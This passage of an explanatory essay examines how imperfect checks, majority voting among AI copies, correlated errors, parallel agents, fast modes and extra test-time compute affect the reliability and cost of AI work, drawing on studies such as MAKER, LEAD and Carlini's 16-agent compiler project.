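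Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. This was rare in METR's small sample, where only one of 27 problems had a patch that the tests rejected but maintainers would accept.

With an exact check, rejecting right answers merely wastes attempts, because the system can try again. With an imperfect one, it also makes the accepted answers less reliable. If right answers pass with probability c, the formula becomes

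cp / (cp + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the weak model's check still accepts 2% of wrong answers but also rejects half of the right ones. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from about 50% to 34%, because each time the check rejects a right answer, the model tries again and may produce a wrong answer that the check accepts.

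## When agreement among copies makes an answer more reliable

Many answers can't be checked, even imperfectly. A company can't test which of two software designs will be easier to maintain in three years, but it can ask many copies of an AI and take the answer that most of them give. This method, called consensus, needs only extra attempts. It can turn mediocre answers into very reliable ones, as long as the copies mostly make different mistakes.

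### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a jury chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each juror is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches one if p is above one half and zero if p is below one half.

| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
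|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | almost 100% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote even if most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong attempts don't agree on the same answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a formula by which the most common answer among 101 independent attempts is right at least 93% of the time. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, that answer will usually win, and adding more attempts makes this more likely.

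### Voting over one model's answers

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2022 and called it self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, reasoning differently each time. The system then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Finding the most common answer is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but much harder when they are essays, because no two essays match.

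An occasional right answer is enough for coverage but not for self-consistency, which picks the most common answer. If a model is right on only 10% of its attempts, the right answer will probably lose the vote unless the wrong answers are very scattered.

Copies can also debate, which means each one reads the others' answers and may revise its own. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether such methods beat even a single well-prompted model, so debate has no established advantage over plain voting.

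Debate among copies can be more or less accurate than a majority vote, depending on whether right arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones. If three copies each have an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. If a copy with the right answer always persuades the others, debate succeeds whenever at least one copy starts out right, which happens 94% of the time. If a copy with a wrong answer always persuades the others, debate succeeds only when all three start out right, which happens 22% of the time. Copies of the same model may well find the same bad argument convincing.

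### Votes that go wrong together

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, which copies of an AI rarely do. Let c be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if one voter's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always err on the same questions.

If each vote has variance v, the total of n votes has variance nv + n(n − 1)cv, because every pair of voters adds some shared variation. The average vote then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. For m independent voters it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

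m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

A thousand voters with a correlation of c = 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters. Adding 9,000 more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1/c, which is ten here.

The effective number describes how much the average vote fluctuates, but not whether it settles on the right answer. That depends on why the voters err together. They may share noise, such as a garbled log file they all read, in which case a clean copy of the file or a differently worded question can produce better votes. If they share a blind spot, they will give the same wrong answer however often someone repeats or rewords the question.

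Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on average, but has a 90% chance of being right on 60 out of every 100 questions and a 15% chance on the other 40. A majority vote of 101 attempts gets nearly all of the 60 right and nearly all of the 40 wrong. The vote is therefore right 60% of the time, the same as a single attempt, whereas Condorcet's independent voters reached 98%. If the software company's 300 copies had voted on what to build, they would probably have confirmed their mistake.

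*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how strongly real models' errors are correlated. Li and Hai had 28 models give yes-or-no judgements on factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item four times, once with no randomness and three times with some, for a total of 174,384 votes.

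Their analysis assumes that each voter forms a hidden score, partly from a factor all voters share and partly from one of its own. The latent correlation ρ is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the shared factor. Even with an unlimited number of voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. For pairs of freely downloadable models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. If ρ is 0.58 and each voter is right 60% of the time, an unlimited number of voters will be right only 63% of the time.

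Taking the majority of three repeated votes by one model barely reduced the cost of mistakes. The median latent correlation between repeated votes was 1.00. Mistakes are harder to outvote on yes-or-no tasks, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer.

Li and Hai gained more by changing the number of yes votes needed for acceptance. When accepting a bad program does more harm than rejecting a good one, a committee should require more than a simple majority. Averaged over their committees and several ratios between these two harms, the loss from mistakes was 60.3 on their scale with a simple majority. It fell to 52.5 when they chose the threshold to suit the ratio but assumed independent errors, and to 50.8 when they also accounted for correlation between errors. They set the thresholds on half of the items and measured the losses on the other half.

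### A million steps without an error

Voting improves reliability far more when a task consists of small steps and the errors at each step are random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a system called MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate dropped to zero beyond that. A model with a 1% chance of error per move makes its first error after about 100 moves on average.

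MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. Each call includes the position of the disks, the previous move and a simple rule. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns the move and the new position, which the system passes to the next call. The calls leave out the long history of earlier moves, which could confuse the model.

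For each move, the system collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that models tend to write longer replies when they go wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long or wrongly formatted replies also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

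The effect of k follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so the right answer wins with probability

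1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing the whole task is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. For 20 disks, the results are:

| Lead needed (k) | Each vote is right 99% of the time | Each vote is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | almost 100% |

Requiring a lead one vote larger can therefore turn a probable failure into a near-certain success. Even if each vote were right only 90% of the time, a lead of eight would give a 98% chance of completing the task. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so if each vote is right 99% of the time, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

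Small steps are essential, because votes on a long sequence of moves agree only if every move matches. If each copy gets 99% of moves right, asking it for 1,000 moves at a time would multiply the expected cost by about 23,000.

Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves and calculated the cost of a run with a 95% chance of success. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected total cost, by thousands of dollars. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

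The system used gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3 and made every move correctly. The run took more than 3.1 million replies, because each move needed at least three. If a reply cost a tenth of a cent, the total would be a little over $3,100. Copies can vote at the same time, but each move depends on the position left by the one before, so at five seconds a move the run would take two months.

Most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18. On that move, several copies misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. The correct move still won, but if enough copies had made the same mistake to outvote it, that single error would have ruined the whole solution.

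The experiment is strong evidence that voting can remove random slips from a cheap model's work. It is much weaker evidence about judgement, because Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a plan from devising one, and people supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. The researchers also acknowledged that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. In a smaller experiment, copies voted on how to break multiplication problems into parts as well as on the answers, and solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones. But research may lack the known method and definite answer that multiplication has.

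### A few hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which step-by-step voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two colours. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 checkers a side. The models again received the strategy in advance.

Most steps caused almost no errors, but on a few the chance of error was above one half. On these steps, OpenAI's o4-mini usually chose the right move but then copied the new position wrongly, often leaving one red checker out of a long row of identical ones. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes, one wrong answer gets 60%, and voting continues until one leads by three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten lowers that to less than 2%.

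LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, makes the model look ahead on doubtful steps. Several copies of the model first answer separately, and the system accepts their answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the system has the model predict the next eight steps instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It rejects any forecast that contradicts a move it has already made. Each remaining forecast counts as a vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

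| Checkers a side | Moves | One answer per step | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The table shows the share of puzzles that o4-mini solved, with each figure based on 50 runs. On the two larger puzzles, LEAD used about four and a half times as many tokens as voting.

Looking ahead can expose a mistake because a wrong position may lead to contradictions a few moves later. Starting from an earlier position also helps, because the model reaches the hard step by a different route. On one step, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. When Pushkin and Abbé used only forecasts from the present position, o4-mini's success with 12 checkers a side fell from 56% to 4%.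 The model could do the hard step, but repeating the same question didn't bring out that ability.

LEAD still fails when all the first votes agree on a wrong answer, because it then doesn't look ahead. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on 17 checkers a side that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first votes to 70. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles but used about 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

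Different models mostly struggled with different steps. This suggests that in a mixed group, the other models might outvote one that gets a step wrong, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test such a group.

### Votes among different models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 different models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Legal experts reviewed the questions, and the models answered without internet access. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

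When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because models fail together. But the 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so voting would still have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model when the models differ in ability. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right only 87% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. If the weaker two are right 85% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time. The Colombian models ranged from 58% to 90.5%, and their votes counted equally.

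At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7%. Manrique and colleagues take their figure to mean that the models collectively contain the answers but voting can't extract them. With so few possible answers, the figure is weak evidence for that.

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two different prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

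Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for such judges, the three together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Individually they were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers, they averaged 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Across six leading models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did.

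The leading models shared far fewer errors with the small ones. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges on RewardBench, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three leading models alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same mixture had the most accurate majority vote of any panel, at 71.3%. Adding judges whose errors are less correlated helps a panel, unless those judges make many more errors.

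Ignoring shared errors can also lead a company to see improvements that aren't there. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly used the ten small judges to compare two sets of answers. When they treated every vote as independent evidence, they found a statistically significant difference in up to 28% more of the comparisons than when they counted each pair of answers once.

Liu's results are much more favourable to mixed panels. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) independently solved the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Their most common answer was right on 70.0% of the problems. Self-consistency with 32 answers from Qwen3-235B reached only 43.3%, and accuracy barely improved after the first eight answers.

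With 30 problems, that is 21 right answers against 13. The panel may have done better because its other models were better than Qwen, so Liu also compared panels of the same size and average accuracy. Different models still beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, as the Colombian result also suggests.

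The drop from 0.68 to 0.47 is modest, so the form of the answers probably matters a great deal too. Liu gives a formula for how often all M members of a panel agree on the same wrong answer:

s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

In Liu's model, if four AI models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, all four are wrong on about 11% of questions. How often they agree on the same wrong answer depends on the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. If that chance is 10%, they agree on the same wrong answer about once in 90,000 questions. If it is 90%, they do so on 7.5% of questions.

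A wrong answer in a mathematics competition can be any of hundreds of numbers, whereas a multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong options. Liu's panel never gave a unanimous wrong answer to the competition problems. It gave one on 3.0% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. Some of the shared mistakes in science occurred because all the models followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another.

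### When a mixed panel is worth its cost

Mixing models is most likely to help when they are about equally good and tend to give different wrong answers. A company can test this on about a hundred questions whose answers it knows. If one model is clearly best, the company should usually rely on it instead of giving weaker models an equal vote. If the models share most of their errors, more votes will mainly add false confidence.

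Even when voting doesn't help, disagreement between models can show which answers need checking. In Liu's tests on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. A company could accept those answers and send the rest to a person or a better model. The same policy is risky in science, since unanimous answers to the GPQA questions were right only 77% of the time.

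A company can also save money by asking two models first and calling the other two only when they disagree. On AIME 2024, this kept Liu's 70.0% success rate with an average of 3.2 calls per problem. On MATH-500, it matched the full panel with an average of 2.2 calls.

Whether a panel is worth paying for depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose three extra calls at 5 cents each raise accuracy from 85% to 90%. The panel then prevents one error per 20 questions, at a cost of $3. That is cheap if an error would waste half an hour of an engineer's time. A choice between research projects could justify spending much more, but the judge study gives little reason to expect that a vote among leading models would improve that choice.

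## More copies, faster copies or a better model

A company that wants more from its AI can pay for extra copies, faster copies or a better model. Forecasters compare these options by estimating how much each would speed up research.

### What extra copies add

In most forecasting models, each doubling of the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, which is less than two. The pace then grows as n^p, where n is the number of researchers working in parallel and p is below one. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example in which three times as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, so p is log 1.5 / log 3, or about 0.37. With that value, doubling the number of AI copies adds 29% to the pace, and 10,000 copies make progress only about 30 times as fast as one. Adding one more copy to those 10,000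 contributes about a thousandth of what the first one did.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models AI research after AI has fully automated it, and separates the number of copies from their speed:

pace of progress ∝ (n^λ × s)^α × C^(1−α)

Here s is serial speed, C is computing power, λ is the discount for working in parallel, and α is the importance of labour relative to computing power. Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5. The part in brackets is research labour, which rises in proportion to serial speed but only with the number of copies to the power 0.6. Thirty times as many copies therefore supply 7.7 times as much research labour, while copies that think 30 times as fast supply 30 times as much. With computing power fixed, the pace of progress is multiplied by the square root of each figure, which is 2.8 for the extra copies and 5.5 for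 the extra speed.

A thirtyfold speedup is more useful than thirty copies, because the copies need thirty different useful tasks and someone has to combine their results. But running the model faster doesn't shorten the time it spends waiting. If half the time on a task originally went to waiting for tests, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of two.

### Where the power comes from

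The economist Charles Jones included a power of this kind in a 1995 model of economic growth to account for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that building a second copy of a factory doubles the output of goods, but a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

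Suppose there are 100 promising ideas, and each copy picks one to test without knowing what the others have picked. Ten copies test 9.6 different ideas on average, 100 copies test 63, and 1,000 copies test practically all of them. The first ten copies rarely duplicate each other's work, but copies beyond the first thousand add almost nothing. No single power fits this whole range, so one that fits teams of 100 may greatly overestimate the benefit of adding copies to teams of 100,000.

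There is little evidence for any particular power. Forethought says it knows of no good evidence for its 0.6. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* used 0.4 as about the harshest discount he had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Fifty times as many workers do 10.5 times as much work at a power of 0.6, but only 4.8 times as much at 0.4.

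Forethought also gives a range for the combined power p, which is λ times α and applies to the pace of progress. Its median is 0.3, with bounds of 0.15 and 0.6. The bounds have very different consequences:

| Combined power p | Pace with 2 copies | With 100 copies | With 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 0.37 (Davidson's example) | 1.3 | 5.5 | 30 |
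| 0.6 | 1.5 | 16 | 250 |

Trammell doubts that a constant power holds at very large numbers of researchers. In his example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because somebody has to find, install and test each improvement before moving on to the next. He proposes that a field's tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work limit how many researchers it can use at any moment. Better tools raise the limit, but developing them is itself research.

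More AI copies than people may be able to work usefully on a problem at once, because the copies begin with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But they also have similar biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He notes that researchers have barely studied how well research can be divided among workers. To test this, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

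### Putting a price on quality

A better model is harder to put on the same scale as more or faster copies, because it may have ideas that the old model would never have had. Davidson converts quality into numbers of people by asking how many average researchers would make progress as fast as researchers who are slightly better than average. He then assumes that each further step in quality is worth as much as the one before.

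In his example, researchers who are one standard deviation more productive than average are equivalent to three times as many average researchers and make progress 1.5 times as fast. At two standard deviations, they are equivalent to nine times as many. At six, they are equivalent to 729 times as many and make progress about 11 times as fast.

Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could do what a genius does, and that literal copies wouldn't remain equally useful in such enormous numbers. He hopes these two errors roughly cancel, because most of the "copies" in his model stand for better quality. They may not cancel for rare talent. One critic argued that an AI more intelligent than anyone before it would find many ideas that were easy for it and nearly impossible for everyone else. Davidson guessed that the returns to ability do rise towards the very top. If so, his method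 undervalues the best models.

An estimate based on a survey of AI researchers for *AI 2027* suggests that a company with only top researchers would be 6.25 times as productive as one with only median researchers. If that means 6.25 times the pace of progress, and progress grows with the number of researchers to the power of 0.37, the second company would need about 143 times as many people to keep up. This is only a survey of opinion, but it shows how quickly copies become a poor substitute for quality when their returns diminish this steeply. Davidson expects better quality to drive a large part of future progress, and probably most of it, partly because companies will already have so many copies.

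### Why speed costs money

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains why a faster AI costs more per token. To produce one token, a chip has to read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. This takes much longer than the calculation, so the company running the model processes many users' requests together and reads the parameters once for all of them.

If a model has 8 billion parameters and occupies 16 gigabytes, a chip that reads 3.3 terabytes a second takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the parameters, which allows about 206 tokens a second. If the chip also does a quadrillion operations a second, the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds. Under ideal conditions, the chip can therefore serve about 300 users at once, each at 206 tokens a second, for the same cost as serving one. Beyond 300 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and everyone's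 answers slow down.

To go faster than this, the company has to split the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of it. The chips must then combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes time. They also exchange more data when they serve more users at once. A fast service therefore needs more chips and fewer users per chip, which raises the price of each token. Past a certain number of chips, the communication delays outweigh the time saved on reading, and spending more on chips no longer makes the model faster.

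Erdil's estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, imply that doubling its speed can raise the price about 170-fold. Eight chips serving 58 requests at once can give each user 61 tokens a second for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens a second, on 48 chips. Serving one user at a time at that speed would cost about $219 per million tokens, at Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour per chip. Speeds in between cost far less.

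Larger models are also slower. Erdil finds that the top speed of models that use all their parameters falls roughly with the square root of their size, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. A company that chooses a bigger model for its quality may therefore lose some serial speed.

One way round this is to use a fast, weak model to speed up a strong one. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one, then the small model continues from there. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the text has the same quality as the large model's own. If the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54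 to $7.33. This is generate-and-test with an excellent check, but it makes the strong model faster without improving its judgement.

### What fast modes cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced fast modes in 2026, though OpenAI had already sold quicker responses as Priority Processing. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, a February blog post, described Anthropic's first fast mode, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same gain in speed cost only twice the ordinary price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 API prices & adds faster Sol mode*, reported the same terms for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Speed cost more in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where WorkOS, a software company, reports 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the credits.

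We can use Forethought's formula to compare these offers with spending the same money on extra copies at ordinary speed. In the table, we assume that λ is 0.6 and that the copies never have to wait.

| Fast mode | Price multiple | Research labour from extra speed | Research labour from extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6 | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | 2.5 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
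| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 2 | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |

Running 2.5 times as fast is worth paying up to about 4.6 times the price, so more copies were the better buy at the first price, and speed is clearly better at the later one. With a λ of 0.4, speed would have been the better choice even in February.

Waiting can reverse this result. If a copy spends half its time waiting for tests to run, fast mode makes it only 1.43 times as fast overall, less than the gain from a second copy. At twice the price, fast mode is the better buy only if the copy spends less than about 43% of its time waiting.

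Speed is worth more when a person is waiting for the AI. Suppose an engineer on $60 an hour waits ten minutes while Claude Opus 5.5 writes 30,000 tokens at ordinary speed, which costs 60 cents. Fast mode costs another 60 cents but cuts the wait to four minutes, saving $6 of her time. Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends the faster setting for live debugging and rapid changes to code, and ordinary speed for long tasks that the AI does on its own. The quality of the answers is the same in both modes, so a copy with poor judgement also makes bad decisions 2.5 times as fast in fast mode.

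### Dividing one job among agents

In 1975 the computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. New members have to learn the job, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Eight workers who all talk to one another form 28 pairs, and 32 workers form 496.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether AI agents have the same trouble. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and reviewed the results. In the third, the agents all exchanged messages, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct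 messages between agents. Teams and single agents had the same total allowance of work, so the more of it a team used to communicate, the less it had left for the task.

The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team that exchanges messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
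| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The financial questions split easily into parts. One agent could read the news about regulation while a second studied company filings and a third studied how a merger would affect operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The success rate was 81% higher than a single agent's.

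In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on these tasks.

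Across all tasks and teams, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, though teams helped a lot on the tasks that suited them. Teams whose agents worked separately usually did worst. Their answers weren't compared or put to a vote, so one agent's mistakes went straight into the result. The teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

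Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This is only a rough rule, since one kind of team still did better on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

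The experiment's teams had at most four agents, so it can't show what happens with hundreds. It also measured success for a fixed amount of work, but a company may gladly pay for extra work from a team that is no more accurate than one agent if the team finishes sooner.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build the same web applications and counted the tokens they used. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, while the total kept rising as teams grew. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size, but this is weak evidence, since an agent may use few tokens because it has little to do. The comparison of team sizes also did not measure the quality of the applications or the time the agents took. Wu and colleagues also designed a team with specialised roles and a coordinator, which did about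 as well as existing systems for a similar number of tokens but took longer.

### Sixteen agents build a compiler

A large project at Anthropic shows both the value of parallel agents and the point at which they interfere with one another. In February 2026, the researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

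The agents had no coordinator. Each one claimed a task by writing a note in a shared folder, did the work and merged its changes with everyone else's. This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because every agent could choose a different one. It stopped working when the agents moved on to compiling Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one.

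Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established and trusted compiler. His system compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to lie in those few files. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. This turned one big task into many small ones with their own checks, so the extra agents became useful again.

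The compiler had serious defects. It relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all optimisations switched off. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. The agents were very cheap, at 20 cents a line, but a C compiler is an unusually favourable case because its specification is known, good tests already exist, and a person had decided that it was worth building. People contributed mainly by designing the tests and working out why the agents were stuck.

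### More attempts, longer thinking or a stronger model

On a single task, a company can pay for several separate attempts, let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or use a stronger model once.

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. Four independent attempts will include at least one right answer 59% of the time. Suppose also that a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time if the model thinks for four times as long. If a company can check answers perfectly, the four attempts are better, and they can run at the same time. If it has no way to choose among the answers, it has to pick one at random and will be right only 20% of the time, so longer thinking is twice as good.

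In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell and colleagues compared these options using a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. They found that the best choice depended on difficulty. Repeatedly revising the answer helped most on easier problems, where the model's first attempt usually took roughly the right approach. Harder problems needed a wider search among different approaches. Choosing the method according to difficulty matched the results of ordinary best-of-n with about a quarter of the computing power.

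One experiment compared a small model, given extra computing power for its answers, with a model about 14 times as large. When both used the same total computing power, the small model could do better on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better, and extra attempts by the small one helped very little.

Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, have since made longer thinking an ordinary option, but it doesn't always help. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested it in machine translation, where models with extra reasoning cost substantially more to run and scored slightly over one percentage point worse on an automatic measure of quality. A likely reason is that translating a sentence, unlike solving a mathematics problem, involves few intermediate steps that a model can work out or check.

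On software bugs, several attempts by a weaker model can cost more or less than one by a stronger model. Eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano were as successful as one by Claude Opus 4.5 but cost slightly more, whereas five by DeepSeek's model cost much less than one by GPT-4o.

These comparisons go out of date quickly because prices change. Tarre reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% in July 2026. Luna's output price fell from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens, and Terra's fell from $15 to $12. As a result, Terra went from costing 2.5 times as much as Luna to costing ten times as much.

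If checking answers is free and perfectly accurate, and both models use the same number of tokens, the average cost of a right answer is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. Before the price cut, Luna was therefore cheaper only on problems where it succeeded at least 40% as often as Terra. The cut lowered that threshold to 10%. Neither model had improved, but repeated attempts by Luna, the weaker model, now made sense for many more tasks. The cut made no difference on problems that Luna never solves.

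## What happens to finished output in software and mathematics

Inexpensive AI attempts give a company more code or proofs, but these have little value until someone uses them. Programmers have to review code and release it, and customers have to want it. Mathematicians have to understand a proof before they can build on it. Estimates of how much AI adds differ considerably depending on whether researchers measure single tasks, merged code, released products or published theorems.

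### Time saved on single tasks

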